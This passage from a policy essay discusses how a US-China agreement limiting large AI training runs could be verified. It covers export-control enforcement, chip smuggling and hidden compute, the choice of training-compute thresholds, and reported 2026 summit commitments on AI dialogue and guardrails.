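Avellar and Grunewald see checks on exported chips as a chance to test methods that an agreement could use later. Counting chips in Johor would give inspectors useful practice, but trust is harder to carry over to an agreement. A Malaysian operator may accept an American company's location software to get more chips, whereas the Chinese government would worry that the software was collecting the locations of military targets. For a treaty, both sides would need to examine the software and agree on who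 holds the keys.

Export controls may still help a future agreement by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part, but they also push some chips into hiding. Which effect is larger depends on enforcement, and the smuggling estimates suggest that enforcement has been too weak to get the benefit without many chips being hidden.

Washington could offer China legal access to chips in return for inspections. This resembles the nuclear bargain, which gives countries peaceful technology if they accept inspectors. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that checking how buyers use exported chips could allow more sales than banning exports to whole countries. But Beijing has been holding back chips that Washington had already licensed, so the offer may be worth less to China than American negotiators assume.

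### Optimists and sceptics

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed to start very soon. Most of the technical methods need years more work, but inspectors inside a data centre can often make up for missing technology. Scher and colleagues go further and say their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Writing in 2025, they doubted that large, secret, state-run AI sites existed. Both papers assume or require far more political will than exists today.

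Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical. They think governments could track new chips and monitor declared sites, but expect that as the limit is lowered, the search for hidden capacity will fail first. If inspectors can't find that capacity, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-H100e figure depends on a single study of public evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better. Ansari adds that chip production may spread to more companies and countries before the necessary hardware is ready.

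Much of this disagreement is about where to set the limit. If the United States and China both admitted inspectors, they could probably verify a ban on training above 10^27 operations with methods that mostly exist. A violator would need something like 80,000 H100s for a year, and it would be hard to gather that many chips unnoticed, even smuggled ones. A ban at 10^24 would be harder to verify because a few hundred chips would be enough to break it. Scher and colleagues themselves expect their 16-chip rule to be challenging to enforce.

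The higher limit is easier to check because it forbids much less. It would allow training runs more than 300 times the size of the one behind DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. That might suit governments that want to oversee the largest projects, but not those that think the next generation of models could be catastrophic. Every year of smuggling makes the stricter agreement they want harder to verify.

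### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. A treaty, unlike a dialogue, would need a shared definition.

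The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day BIS's remote-access rule took effect. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it in detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

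None of these reported commitments limits training or requires chip counts or inspections. They resemble the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues sketch, in which the two governments first issue joint declarations and open secure channels. Later, they would confidentially tell each other the location and size of their important data centres and when a very large training run is about to begin.

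The two governments could start by exchanging lists of their sites of more than 100,000 H100e. This would give away little, because each side can probably see most of the other's sites already. Each could compare the other's list with its own satellite images to find out how well it can spot data centres before it has to rely on doing so.
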